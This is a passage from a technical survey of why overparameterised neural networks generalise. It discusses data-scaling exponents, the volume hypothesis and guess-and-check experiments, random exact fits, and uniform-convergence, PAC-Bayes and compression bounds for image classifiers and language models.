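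They then trained transformers from scratch on samples of different sizes. Most of the transformers had about 98 million weights, and the largest had 600 million. On WikiText, the measured exponent was between 0.147 and 0.161 across all eight sample sizes, within the predicted range. On TinyStories, the predicted range was 0.172 to 0.198. The measured exponent was between 0.177 and 0.195 for the five smallest samples, but between 0.149 and 0.175 when the fit included all twelve, so agreement weakens with larger samples. Some weakening is expected as the horizon approaches the longest context the model can process.

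A more detailed test looked at the loss separately for each context length m. If the theory is right, multiplying the loss by m^g and dividing the number of tokens by m^(2b) should make all the curves coincide. The curves lined up closely for both collections. For one type of transformer on TinyStories, however, they matched best with b at about 0.65, well outside the measured range. That value would give a loss exponent of 0.25, yet the model's overall learning curve remained compatible with 0.185. Cagnetta and colleagues do not explain this discrepancy.

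The theory assumes that the model learns quickly within its horizon. If its remaining errors there fall as n^(−δ), with δ smaller than g/(2b), those errors set the exponent instead. For contexts of up to 12 tokens on TinyStories, every measured δ was larger than 0.185, as the theory requires. Cagnetta and colleagues expect kernels and shallow networks to fail this condition, because the number of possible contexts grows so fast with context length. They base this on artificial grammars that such methods fail to learn, and they did not train kernels on the two text collections.

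The predicted exponent is also not a strict limit. On some artificial languages, convolutional networks improve faster than the theory predicts, because they apply the same features at every position. The experiments on real text also only reached horizons of a few tens of tokens, which is a few sentences at most. It is not yet known whether the same law holds for trillions of tokens and contexts of 100,000 or more.

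These language models need not reach zero training loss, because Cagnetta and colleagues chose the number of passes, the learning rate and the weight decay to minimise loss on held-out text. Their theory therefore explains how networks that learn features can gain from more data, but not why an exact fit would do well.

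## Whether good generalisation needs gradient descent

Nearly every network described so far was trained with some form of gradient descent. Their low test error could come from the particular exact fits that gradient descent reaches, or from the networks themselves, if most of their exact fits predict about equally well.

Huang, Emam and colleagues (2020) gave early evidence for the second view in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*. They trained the same convolutional network with 11 gradient-based methods and two that use no gradients. Every method gave a far lower test error than a linear model, so they attributed good generalisation largely to the geometry of the loss.

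A stricter test removes the search altogether. Guess and check draws all the weights at random, repeatedly, until the network classifies every training example correctly. This samples randomly from all the exact fits, so a type of solution comes up more often only if it fills more of the weight space. According to the volume hypothesis, solutions that generalise well fill most of the weight space occupied by exact fits. If this is true, gradient descent needs no special bias towards good solutions, because nearly any method that reaches an exact fit would reach a good one.

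### Why random weights favour simple functions

Many different settings of the weights compute the same function, and some functions have far more settings than others. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) summarise the evidence on this in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*. Valle-Pérez and colleagues showed in 2019 that the probability of obtaining a function from random weights varies by orders of magnitude and falls roughly exponentially with the function's complexity, a tendency known as simplicity bias. Mingard and colleagues found in 2025 that drawing the weights in a way that makes the network behave chaotically weakens this bias and worsens generalisation.

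*How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (Buzaglo, Harel et al., 2024) explains the effect with strings of bits. Suppose each string describes a function, and any bits after the first end marker have no effect. If 1,000 bits are drawn at random, a function with a 20-bit description comes up about once in a million draws, because only the first 20 bits have to match. A function with a 40-bit description comes up about once in a trillion. All strings are equally likely, but many more of them describe the simpler function. This bias towards simpler functions disappears in a language where each function has exactly one string.

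In a network, the redundancy comes from neurons that don't affect the output. Take a network with 100 inputs, 1,000 hidden neurons and one output, whose weights can each take four values, including zero. It has 102,001 weights, counting the constant that each neuron adds. Suppose a network with only ten hidden neurons computes the target function. The large network computes the same function if ten of its hidden neurons and its output constant have the same weights as in the small network, and the output weights of the other 990 neurons are zero. That fixes 2,011 weights. The remaining 99,990 lead into neurons that don't affect the output, so they can take any of the four values. A random draw therefore matches the target with probability at least 4^(−2,011), or 2^(−4,022). This is tiny, but much larger than the probability of any single setting of all the weights, which is 2^(−204,002).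 Doubling the hidden layer adds 102,000 weights but fixes only 1,000 more.

### Why a random fit improves with more examples

Let p be the probability that a random draw gives a function that agrees with the target on every input that can occur. Such functions fit every training set if the labels contain no noise.

Now consider a function with a test error of at least ε. It gets one random training example right with probability at most 1 − ε, and all n of them with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is below e^(−εn). Averaged over possible training sets, the bad functions that happen to fit therefore have a total probability of at most e^(−εn). The exact fits as a whole have a probability of at least p. On average, then,

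share of exact fits with test error ε or more ≤ e^(−εn)/p.

This share becomes very small once εn exceeds ln(1/p), so a randomly drawn exact fit almost always has a test error below about

ln(1/p)/n.

If p is 2^(−1,000), then ln(1/p) is 693. With 10,000 examples, at most about one exact fit in a thousand has a test error of 7% or more. With 100,000 examples, the same is true for a test error of 0.7% or more. Buzaglo and colleagues proved a version for a single draw, whose test error is below ε with probability at least 1 − δ if n is larger than (ln(1/p) + 3 ln(2/δ))/ε, for δ below 1/5 and p below 1/2.

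The bound explains why test error falls while training error stays at zero. Each new example multiplies the expected volume of any bad function that still fits by at most 1 − ε and leaves the volume of the correct function unchanged, so the bad functions that remain make up a shrinking share of the total volume.

For the network with 1,000 hidden neurons, ln(1/p) is at most 2,788, which gives a test error below about 2.8% with 100,000 examples. Counting all 102,001 weights as if each had to be learned would give a bound of 141%, which guarantees nothing. For random labels, the bound based on p is useless, as it should be. With two classes, a random draw fits n random labels with average probability 2^(−n), so the bound is about 69%, worse than the 50% from guessing.

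The main difficulty is that nobody knows p for real data. Buzaglo and colleagues point out that no network has reached zero test error even on MNIST, so no known network is equivalent to the target. They instead calculated how small an equivalent network would have to be for their bound to match the test errors of standard networks on ImageNet. To match ResNet-18's test error of about 30%, the equivalent network could have only one eighth as many channels in each layer as ResNet-18, or about 241,000 weights. To match ResNet-50's 25%, it could have only one twentieth as many channels as ResNet-50, or about 159,000 weights. There is no evidence that networks this small could label ImageNet perfectly, although they could compute complicated functions.

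If even the best network makes some errors, the number of examples the bound requires grows as 1/ε² instead of 1/ε. The exact-match bound falls as 1/n, whereas the learning curves for images in earlier sections fall much more slowly. If random fits to images follow similarly slow curves, p must be zero or so small that ln(1/p) is far larger than the number of samples tested. The theorem for multi-layer networks also requires weights that take a limited set of values. Buzaglo and colleagues extended it to continuous weights in two-layer networks by assuming that the data lie at least a certain distance from the boundaries of the small network's neurons. That distance was so small for Gaussian inputs that the extension gave no improvement.

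### Experiments with up to 32 examples

Guess and check quickly becomes impractical as the training set grows. Guessing labels at random would get 32 two-class examples right about once in 4.3 billion tries, and each further example would double the number of tries. Random networks can need fewer or more tries than this, but the number still grows exponentially with the number of examples.

In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) used guess and check to argue that good generalisation does not depend strongly on the optimiser. According to slides for their talk, they drew the weights of LeNet, a small convolutional network with over 10,000 weights, uniformly between −1 and 1 until the network fitted the training images. The training sets contained 2 to 32 images from two classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10. A network of this size could have fitted its training images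 perfectly and still misclassified all 10,000 test images. The networks found by guessing nevertheless did much better than linear models, and about as well as networks trained by stochastic gradient descent.

That last comparison holds only between networks with similar training losses, after rescaling the weights of each layer to a standard size. Most random fits had higher losses than the trained networks, and according to the slides, gradient descent would do "much much better" without this grouping. Comparing only networks with similar losses therefore removes much of what gradient descent contributes. For larger samples, Chiang and colleagues used two other gradient-free searches, one of which changes a single weight at a time. These also generalised about as well as gradient descent, but they don't sample exact fits at random, so their results are not direct evidence for the volume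 hypothesis.

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, also found that starting weights between −1 and 1 are unusually large for such a network. They produce large outputs, so the loss is almost zero as soon as the classifications are correct, and gradient descent practically stops. Guess and check gives equally good results at any scale, because rescaling a layer's weights in a ReLU network does not change its classifications.

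Peleg and Hein compared 2,000 networks from each method, all of which fitted the same 16 MNIST images of the digits 0 and 7:

| Method | Average test error |
|---|---|
| Guess and check | 17.2% |
| Stochastic gradient descent, weights starting between −1 and 1 | 16.4% |
| Stochastic gradient descent, standard starting weights | 3.7% |

The random fits' test error of 17.2% is far below the 50% from guessing, so even a random fit benefits from the architecture. But gradient descent with standard starting weights makes less than a quarter as many errors. Peleg and Hein also started gradient descent from random exact fits. This improved test accuracy in almost every case, although the training error was already zero, and the networks became about as accurate as those trained from standard starting weights. This is strong evidence that gradient descent has a helpful bias of its own, at least with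 16 examples.

Peleg and Hein then varied the network's width and depth. Wider networks had lower test error after gradient descent, but width hardly changed the test error of random fits or the probability of finding one. Chiang and colleagues had reported that random fits improve with width. Peleg and Hein attribute that to how the earlier work rescaled the weights, and a different rescaling reversed the result. Adding layers made random fits worse and either worsened the results of gradient descent or left them unchanged. They therefore attribute the benefit of width to gradient descent and the harm from depth to the architecture. They stress that the finding about depth may not hold for larger samples, where deeper networks often do very well.

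### Measuring the volume of exact fits with larger samples

Physicists have methods for estimating how many arrangements of a system's particles have a given energy without waiting for rare arrangements to turn up by chance. In *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks’ Generalizability*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied one of these methods to neural networks, treating the weights like the positions of particles. Entropy here is the logarithm of the volume of weight space with a given training loss and test performance.

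They found that, at low training loss, the networks that fill the most volume generally do better on new data than those trained by stochastic gradient descent. This supports the volume hypothesis and also implies that gradient descent can be worse than a random choice. The published version, *High entropy advantage in neural networks generalizability* (2026), reports a larger advantage in narrower networks. Pakman and colleagues note that, in one of the examples, the advantage disappears when the network is wide enough.

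A follow-up by some of the same researchers, *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* (2025), found an even larger advantage in networks that grok. It compares gradient training to cooling a liquid so fast that it sets as a disordered glass. The network gets trapped in a solution that fits the training data exactly but does not generalise. An optimiser based on the physics method removed the delay before generalisation and found solutions that generalised despite having large weights. This counts against the view that grokking depends on small weights, although it does not show that ordinary training would find such solutions.

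Pakman and colleagues suspected that the results of Peleg and Hein and of Yang and colleagues differ because of sample size. To test this, they measured the volume of exact fits with 30, 300 and 600 training images from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, using all ten classes. The networks had between 76,000 and 152,000 weights, each either +1 or −1, so the volume was the number of networks that fit the training images exactly.

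Their method, the Wang–Landau algorithm, is a random walk through the possible networks. At each step, the algorithm proposes flipping a few weights, typically three to nine, and computes how many training and test images the new network would classify correctly. It keeps an estimate of how many networks share each pair of scores, and is more likely to accept a move to a pair with a lower estimate. Each visit to a pair raises its estimate. When the walk visits all pairs about equally often, the estimates are roughly proportional to the true numbers. The walk took up to 645 hours for a single network and sample size.

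The number of networks that fit the training data exactly falls steeply on either side of the most common test accuracy, so a randomly chosen one almost certainly has an accuracy close to it. The next table gives the test error at that most common accuracy for random fits, and the average test error for networks trained by full-batch and stochastic gradient descent. The brackets show how many percentage points lower the trained networks' error is than that of a random fit.

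| Data set | Examples | Network | Random fit | Full-batch gradient descent | Stochastic gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | Base | 71.5% | 41.3% (30.2) | 44.1% (27.4) |
| | | Deeper | 70.5% | 44.8% (25.7) | 53.8% (16.7) |
| | | Wider | 69.1% | 40.5% (28.6) | 42.0% (27.1) |
| | 300 | Base | 33.4% | 16.8% (16.6) | 21.7% (11.7) |
| | | Deeper | 29.5% | 21.2% (8.3) | 23.0% (6.5) |
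| | | Wider | 31.3% | 15.9% (15.4) | 16.4% (14.9) |
| | 600 | Base | 25.0% | 11.5% (13.5) | 18.3% (6.7) |
| | | Deeper | 27.1% | 14.5% (12.6) | 20.0% (7.1) |
| | | Wider | 22.9% | 11.0% (11.9) | 12.7% (10.2) |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | Base | 68.3% | 41.2% (27.1) | 43.7% (24.6) |
| | | Deeper | 67.6% | 46.4% (21.2) | 50.1% (17.5) |
| | | Wider | 66.6% | 38.8% (27.8) | 41.0% (25.6) |
| | 300 | Base | 37.9% | 23.5% (14.4) | 30.6% (7.3) |
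| | | Deeper | 38.5% | 27.2% (11.3) | 32.4% (6.1) |
| | | Wider | 38.0% | 22.5% (15.5) | 23.1% (14.9) |
| | 600 | Base | 32.7% | 23.6% (9.1) | 24.3% (8.4) |
| | | Deeper | 34.4% | 29.0% (5.4) | 27.6% (6.8) |
| | | Wider | 31.9% | 20.4% (11.5) | 20.2% (11.7) |

The column for random fits shows how test error changes with sample size when networks reach zero training error without gradient descent. For the base network on MNIST, test error falls from 71.5% to 25% as the sample grows from 30 to 600 images. Some of the benefit of extra data therefore doesn't depend on how training chooses among exact fits.

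The advantage of gradient descent shrinks in all 12 comparisons as the sample grows from 30 to 300 examples. From 300 to 600, it shrinks in eight and grows in four, although the growth is small compared with the variation in the gradient descent results. Pakman and colleagues conclude that gradient descent matters most with little data, and that the architecture matters more as the sample grows.

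That conclusion depends on measuring gradient descent's advantage in percentage points, which tends to shrink anyway when both errors are falling. The ratio of the errors rises between 30 and 600 training examples in five of the six MNIST comparisons, but falls in all six on Fashion-MNIST. In the base network on MNIST, for example, a random fit makes 1.7 times as many errors as full-batch gradient descent with 30 examples and 2.2 times as many with 600. It is therefore too early to say that random fits would catch up with gradient descent on a full-sized training set.

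Sample size may not fully explain the earlier disagreement. Yang and colleagues selected networks by low training loss, a stricter condition than zero training error. Chiang and colleagues had already found that networks that fit the training data exactly generalise better when their loss is lower, so selecting for low loss may account for part of the high-entropy advantage.

The effects of width and depth also differ between experiments. In the table, widening the network lowers the test error of random fits in five of six cases, whereas Peleg and Hein found almost no change. Extra depth sometimes lowers test error and sometimes raises it. Pakman and colleagues attribute these differences to the particular networks and data sets. Their own networks had only binary weights, unlike standard networks.

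### Width and depth in matrix factorisation

In matrix factorisation, the model is again a product of weight matrices, and the training data are measurements of an unknown low-rank matrix. This setting is simple enough for Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) to prove, in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, that random fits generalise worse as width grows and can generalise better as depth grows.

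Two-by-two matrices show why width hurts generalisation. If the product has a width of one, it is a column times a row, so its rank is at most one and three non-zero entries determine the fourth. With a very large width, each entry is a sum of many independent random terms, and the four entries become almost independent, so three known entries provide almost no information about the fourth. The proof uses the same idea for larger matrices. As the width k grows, the chance that a random fit predicts well approaches the chance for a random draw that ignores the training data, with a difference of order 1/√k for Gaussian weights.

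Gradient descent does not have this problem. Soltanolkotabi and colleagues had already proved that, for a product of two matrices, gradient descent recovers the unknown matrix from suitable measurements if the starting weights are small enough. Together, the two theorems prove that good generalisation sometimes needs gradient descent. Alexander and colleagues also ran experiments on five-by-five matrices of rank one with 15 measurements. As the width grew, random fits became no better than chance, while gradient descent did well at every width.

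Depth has the opposite effect. A product of many random square matrices stretches one direction far more than the others, so after rescaling it is close to a rank-one matrix. If the unknown matrix also has rank one, a random product that matches the measurements is probably close to it. For depth d, the probability of a poor random fit is at most of order 1/d. Buzaglo and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a linear model with one non-zero true coefficient. Writing each coefficient as a product of two or three random weights hardly improved random fits, but using many more weights did.

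Depth unsurprisingly helps in these cases, because it produces simple functions and the target is simple. The theorem on depth covers only products without activation functions and targets of rank one. Peleg and Hein's results on images show that the benefit does not carry over to every network and task.

The theorem on width also applies more narrowly than it may seem to. It fixes the number of measurements and lets the width grow, a setting in which the bound of Buzaglo and colleagues also becomes useless. The theorem covers fits whose training loss is below a fixed threshold, and does not rule out better results if the threshold is made small enough for each width. Matrix factorisation also behaves like a network whose inputs have nothing in common, whereas photographs of similar objects overlap, and even a very wide random network tends to give them related outputs.

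### Most linear classifiers that fit are poor

*How abundant are good interpolators?* (Chen and El Alaoui, 2026) calculates how test error varies across all linear classifiers that fit the training data exactly, when the number of examples n and the dimension d are both large and n/d is small. All but an exponentially small share of these classifiers have nearly the same test error. Gradient descent on the logistic loss reaches a lower test error in a wide range of settings, so classifiers as good as the ones it finds are extremely rare.

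A typical exact fit can have a much higher test error than one found by gradient descent. Suppose each class is a Gaussian cloud with standard deviation 1 in every direction, the two centres are 10 units apart, and there are 100 examples in 10,000 dimensions. If n/d is small enough for the theorem to apply, its equations give a test error of about 43% for a typical exact fit. The first step of gradient descent from zero moves the weights towards the sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by its label of +1 or −1. That direction almost certainly classifies the whole training set correctly, and its test error is about 1.3%.

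A random exact fit does badly because it only has to put each training example on the correct side of the boundary, and it often does so by a small distance. It also has arbitrary weights in the 9,900 directions at right angles to all the training inputs, and these add noise to every prediction on a new input. Gradient descent started from zero leaves the weights in those directions at zero.

Theisen, Klusowski and Mahoney claimed in 2021 that good classifiers are abundant among exact fits. Chen and El Alaoui attribute the disagreement to signal strength. The earlier analysis implicitly requires the distance between the classes to grow with the dimension, and typical exact fits do become good in that case. Typical exact fits also improve as n/d grows.

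However, linear classifiers are a poor test of the volume hypothesis for networks, because each direction of the weight vector gives a different classifier, so there are no idle neurons to make simple functions more common. The result still shows that a huge number of exact fits does not guarantee that most of them generalise well. The volume hypothesis needs redundancy, which networks have, and a target that benefits from it.

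### When every random fit is exactly right

With enough noiseless data, a random fit can have no test error at all. Yoshida, Ishikawa and Imaizumi (2025), in *Zero Generalization Error Theorem for Random Interpolators via Algebraic Geometry*, proved this for regression, where each label is a number and an exact fit must match it exactly. The true parameter set consists of all the weight settings that compute the target function. A random exact fit belongs to this set with probability 1 once

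n ≥ (number of weights) − (dimension of the true parameter set) + 1.

As in the earlier count of equations and weights, each example typically removes one dimension from the set of weight settings that fit the data exactly, but it never removes a setting that computes the target function. After enough examples, almost all the remaining settings compute the target function.

The result applies to the network with 1,000 hidden neurons if its weights are continuous and its activation function is smooth, such as tanh. If ten neurons are enough to compute the target, the true parameter set has at least 99,990 dimensions, because that many weights lead into idle neurons. With 102,001 − 99,990 + 1 = 2,012 examples, or about one for every 50 weights, almost every exact fit is then perfect. For a linear model with a single correct weight vector, the true parameter set has dimension zero, so the theorem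 requires more examples than weights.

This is compatible with the failure of wide matrix factorisations. The experiments used 15 measurements of a five-by-five matrix, which has 25 entries. For a very wide product, the theorem guarantees a perfect fit only with 26 or more measurements.

The theorem requires noiseless labels, a network that can compute the target exactly, and functions smooth enough to have a convergent power series, which excludes ReLU. Matching real-valued labels exactly also provides much more information than choosing correctly between two classes. Yoshida and colleagues proved that weights very close to an exact fit also have a small test error, but a low training loss does not guarantee that the weights are that close. The theorem does not limit the test error below the threshold, so it cannot explain the gradual fall in learning curves.

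## Whether theory can guarantee the test error of an exact fit

The volume theorems describe a typical exact fit, not the network that training returns. It is easy to get a guarantee for that network from new data. If it misclassifies 14.25% of 10,000 held-back images, a standard inequality puts its true test error below 15.5% with 95% confidence. But this doesn't explain why the error is low or why it falls with more examples. Theorists therefore look for bounds that use only the training set and the network, which might identify the property responsible.

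### One bound for every function in a class

Take a class of K classifiers, chosen before anyone sees the data. For any one of them, the probability that its test error exceeds its training error by more than t is at most e^(−2nt²). The probability that this happens to at least one of the K is at most K times as large. Setting that equal to δ and solving for t shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier in the class satisfies

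test error ≤ training error + √((ln K + ln(1/δ))/(2n)).

This is a uniform convergence bound, meaning that it holds for every classifier in the class at once, so it holds for whichever one training selects. With a million classifiers, 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the gap is at most 1.3 percentage points. If the class is instead every setting of Inception's 1,649,402 weights at 32 bits each, the bound is about 1,900 percentage points, which is vacuous because the gap can never exceed 100 points.

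For infinite classes, a measure of capacity replaces ln K. The best known is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. In binary classification, a class has a uniform convergence guarantee that holds for every data distribution if and only if its VC dimension is finite.

A better measure of capacity would not make the bound useful for large networks. Networks can fit 50,000 random labels and have a test error of 90%, so a bound that holds for every source of data must allow a gap of 90 points between training and test error at that sample size. Restricting the bound to true labels doesn't help, because the class still contains networks that fit the training images and misclassify a large batch of others. As Sterkenburg and colleagues point out, this is consistent with the classical theory, which gives the conditions for a guarantee that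 holds for every source of data. A class without such a guarantee may still do well on photographs.

### The floor set by label noise

Belkin and colleagues gave an argument against such bounds, which Sterkenburg and colleagues restate. Suppose label noise gives even the best possible classifier a test error of q. An exact fit has zero training error, so the gap between its test and training error is its test error, which is at least q at every sample size. A bound on the gap that shrinks to zero as n grows therefore cannot hold for a method that always fits noisy labels exactly.

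Sterkenburg and colleagues conclude that bounds on the gap are vacuous in this case. That is slightly too strong, since a bound of 12% would be very informative if q is 10%. But the argument does show that such a bound must be tight, because one that is twice the true gap can never prove that overfitting is benign. The argument is weak when the labels contain almost no noise.

### Norm-based bounds that rise with the sample

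After the random-label experiments, many theorists replaced the number of weights in their bounds with measures of the trained weights' size. They hoped that gradient descent stays in a small part of the function class, where uniform convergence would give useful bounds. *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (Nagarajan and Kolter, 2019) examined how these measures change with sample size. Nagarajan and Kolter trained fully connected networks of depth five on MNIST, one image at a time, until the networks classified 99% of the training images correctly by a fixed margin.

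| Quantity | Dependence on n | Effect of ten times as many examples |
|---|---|---|
| Test error | n^(−0.43) | Divided by 2.7 |
| Distance of the weights from their starting values | At least n^0.4 | Multiplied by 2.5 or more |
| Product of the layers' spectral norms | n | Multiplied by 10 |
| Two well-known norm-based bounds | At least n^0.68 | Multiplied by 4.8 or more |

Norm-based bounds on test error contain a factor of 1/√n, but the norms grow so fast with the sample size n that the bounds increase anyway. Bounds based on the number of weights are very large, but they do fall as n grows.

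Nagarajan and Kolter also trained pairs of networks from the same starting weights on two separate samples. The distance between the two trained networks grew with n, so measuring distances from a better central point would not solve the problem. The distance from the starting weights also grew when they trained with squared loss, so the endless growth of weights under cross-entropy is not the only cause. However, the bounds behaved better with larger batches, so the rise is not universal. Nagarajan's thesis, *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021), considers whether networks have unusual margins just around their training examples, which could explain the failure, but reports no strong evidence of this.

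### A classifier that defeats uniform convergence

Nagarajan and Kolter then constructed a case in which even the tightest uniform bound fails. Each input has a signal part and a noise part. The signal part is 2yu, where y is the label (+1 or −1) and u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n. The noise part has D Gaussian coordinates, each of variance 32/D, so its squared length is about 32. A linear classifier is trained with one gradient step from zero, which sets its weights to the sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by its label.

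With 1,000 examples and D = 1,000,000, the scores are as follows. A positive score is a correct classification.

| Input | Score from the signal | Score from the noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training example | 4 | About 32 | About 36 |
| New example | 4 | 0, give or take 1 | About 4 |
| Training example with its noise part reversed | 4 | About −32 | About −28 |

The classifier has zero training error and a test error of about 0.004%, but it misclassifies every training example once the example's noise is reversed. Gaussian noise is symmetric, so the reversed training set is as likely to occur as the original.

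A uniform bound may ignore a collection of unlucky training sets with total probability δ, and may restrict the class to the classifiers that training produces from the remaining sets. But excluding at least one set from every original-and-reversed pair would require δ to be at least a half. If δ is at most a quarter, both sets of some pairs therefore remain, and the bound has to cover a classifier trained on one set and evaluated on its reverse. That classifier has a test error near zero but an error of 100% on the reversed set, so the bound must be close to 100% even if every classifier in the restricted class has a tiny test error.

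The classifier here does worse on the sample than on new data, which is the reverse of the usual gap. Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge that their theorem does not cover a bound that only limits how far test error can exceed training error. Such a bound would be tiny in their restricted class, but only because every classifier in the class already has a low test error, which is what needed proving. They argue that all existing methods, including the PAC-Bayes bounds described below, in effect limit the gap in both directions.

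An ordinary network can behave the same way. Nagarajan and Kolter trained a two-layer network with 100,000 hidden neurons to distinguish points on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.1. As the number of training examples n grew from about 4,000 to 65,000, the test error fell roughly as 1/√n. When they moved every training point to the other sphere and changed its label to match, the network misclassified all of the moved points. They conjecture that deep networks in general learn a boundary that is simple on a large scale but has tiny distortions around the training examples. This resembles the split into a simple part and a spiky part in benign overfitting.

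### Bounds that cover only exact fits

The reversed training set is a problem because the classifier does not fit it. A bound restricted to exact fits of the sample at hand therefore does not have to cover the classifier paired with that set. Theorists have used this restriction for noiseless data since at least the early 1980s, and in 2020 Zhou and colleagues proposed using it with noisy labels.

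Koehler, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators*, proved that it works for linear regression with Gaussian inputs. With high probability, every exact fit whose weight vector has length at most B satisfies

test error ≤ (1 + γ) B²T/n,

where T is the average squared length of an input and γ is a correction that shrinks as n grows. B must be at least the length of the true weight vector β. In a sharper version, T counts only the weak directions of the data.

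The minimum-norm solution has to grow with n in order to fit the noise. If there are enough weak directions, its length is at most about ‖β‖ + σ√(n/T), and putting this into the bound gives

test error ≤ (σ + ‖β‖√(T/n))², approximately.

This tends to σ², the lowest possible error, if T/n tends to zero. The norm grows without limit, but B²/n stays bounded, and the part that remains is just enough to account for the noise. A growing norm therefore does not by itself rule out a guarantee on test error.

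In the earlier example of benign overfitting, with 1,000 examples and 100,000 weak directions, T is 10. If σ and ‖β‖ are both 1, the length is about 11 and the bound is 1.21, while the actual test error is about 1.02. These figures leave out the corrections. The constant in the proof can be as large as 66, so γ could exceed 6 for this sample, and the guarantee becomes useful only for much larger samples.

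The theorem also applies to exact fits that do not have the smallest norm. A weight vector 10% longer than the minimum raises the bound by only 21%. This supports the idea that the low norm matters, rather than some other property of the minimum-norm solution.

Negrea and colleagues also avoided this problem by applying uniform convergence to a substitute predictor and separately proving that the minimum-norm solution has a similar test error. Bartlett and Long proved that a bound on the excess error cannot be tight if it depends only on the learned predictor and the sample size. Koehler and colleagues reply that their bound also uses the fact that the training error is zero.

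They leave non-Gaussian inputs and deep networks as open problems. Their result does not explain the growing norms that Nagarajan and Kolter measured, because those appeared without added label noise.

### Bounds based on the length of a description

The uniform bound adds the same ln K for every classifier, but it doesn't have to. Before seeing the data, give each classifier h a weight P(h), called its prior probability, so that the weights add up to at most 1. Then allow classifier h a share δP(h) of the failure probability in place of δ/K. The same calculation gives

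test error ≤ training error + √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ))/(2n))

for all classifiers at once. The size of the class no longer matters. If every classifier has the same prior probability, this is the uniform bound again, as *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) points out. The bound improves only if the classifiers that fit the data are ones with a high prior probability.

PAC-Bayes bounds, which McAllester introduced in the 1990s, extend this to a network drawn at random from a distribution Q. They replace ln(1/P(h)) with the Kullback–Leibler divergence between Q and P, which measures how much Q differs from the prior P. If many similar networks do equally well, Q can spread over all of them, which makes the bound smaller.

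A compression bound gets its prior from a code. If a fixed code describes h in k bits, its prior probability can be 2^(−k), and each bit adds ln 2 to the numerator. For an exact fit, the square root is unnecessary, for the same reason as in the earlier bound for random exact fits. The bound is then

test error ≤ (k ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/n.

Guaranteeing Inception's test error of 14.25% from 50,000 images would require describing the fitted network in about 10,300 bits (1.3 kilobytes), or one bit for every 160 weights.

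Label noise also limits how low a description-length bound on test error can go. An exact fit reproduces every training label from the inputs, so its description must contain the noise. If two-class labels are wrong at random 10% of the time, encoding the noise takes at least 0.47 bits per example on average. The bound for an exact fit then averages at least 32% at every sample size, or 28% in its tightest form. By comparison, the test error of one-nearest-neighbour prediction tends to 18% as the sample grows, and the lowest possible error is 10%. Description length therefore cannot prove that an exact fit to noisy labels is benign.

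### The guarantees reached for image classifiers

Dziugaite and Roy obtained the first non-vacuous bound for deep networks in 2017, a test error of at most 16.1% on a two-class version of MNIST. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues extended such bounds to harder data sets in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (2022). They trained each network by adjusting a small number of coordinates, which a fixed random matrix turned into changes to all the weights. They rounded the coordinates to a few values and compressed the result. The starting weights and the matrix come from a random number generator, so they add almost nothing to the length of the network's compressed description.

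Their best MNIST network took up 0.38 kilobytes. The formula with the square root allows a gap of about 13 percentage points at that size. They used a tighter formula to get a bound of 11.6% on the test error itself. The table gives their bounds on test error, all with 95% confidence.

| Data set | Prior fixed in advance | Prior from training on another data set | Prior from part of the training set |
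|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 11.6% | 9.0% | 1.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 32.8% | 28.2% | 10.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 58.2% | 35.1% | 16.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 94.6% | 81.3% | 44.4% |
| ImageNet | 93.5% | – | 40.9% |

The values in the last column look far better than they are, because Lotfi and colleagues first trained a network on some of the images and then bounded only what it learned from the rest. They found that almost all the learning happened in the first stage, which the bound does not cover, so the result was little more than an ordinary test on held-out images. They conclude that only a prior chosen without the training data can explain the whole learning process. Pretraining on another data set has a similar drawback, because the bound does not explain that earlier learning.

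The bounds in the first column depend on the structure of the data. When Lotfi and colleagues shuffled the labels of CIFAR-10, every bound rose to 100%, because a description of a network that fitted the shuffled labels was longer than the training data. When they shuffled the pixels, convolutional networks became harder to compress and lost their advantage over fully connected ones.

Lotfi and colleagues also infer that the biases of stochastic training are not needed to explain generalisation, because full-batch and stochastic gradient descent gave bounds of 75.3% and 74.7% for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. This inference is less secure, since test error could differ greatly despite such similar, loose bounds. They acknowledge that their bounds favour smaller networks, although larger ones usually generalise better, and that the bounds apply only to the compressed networks. Compression trades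 training error against size, so the network with the best bound may not fit its training data exactly.

For a description of fixed length, the gap that the bound allows between training and test error falls as 1/√n, or as 1/n for an exact fit. But a larger training set may need a longer description. If test error falls as n^(−0.1), as it does for kernels on CIFAR-10, an exact-fit bound falls at the same rate only if the description's length grows as n^0.9. The main results of Lotfi and colleagues are for complete training sets, so they do not show how fast this length grows with n.

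### The guarantees reached for language models

*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) bounds the loss of language models with up to billions of weights. These models were not exact fits. They had about 20 training tokens per weight and a training loss of around 2 nats per token (a nat is the unit of cross-entropy with natural logarithms).

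The main quantity in the bound is C, the information in the weights per training token. With three bits per weight and 20 tokens per weight, C is about 0.1. The largest term multiplies C by the loss from guessing uniformly among 50,000 tokens, about 11 nats. With the smaller terms added, the bound allows test loss to exceed training loss by about 1.8 nats. This gives a substantial but loose guarantee that test loss is at most about 3.8 nats, equivalent to a choice among 45 equally likely tokens, compared with seven for the training loss.

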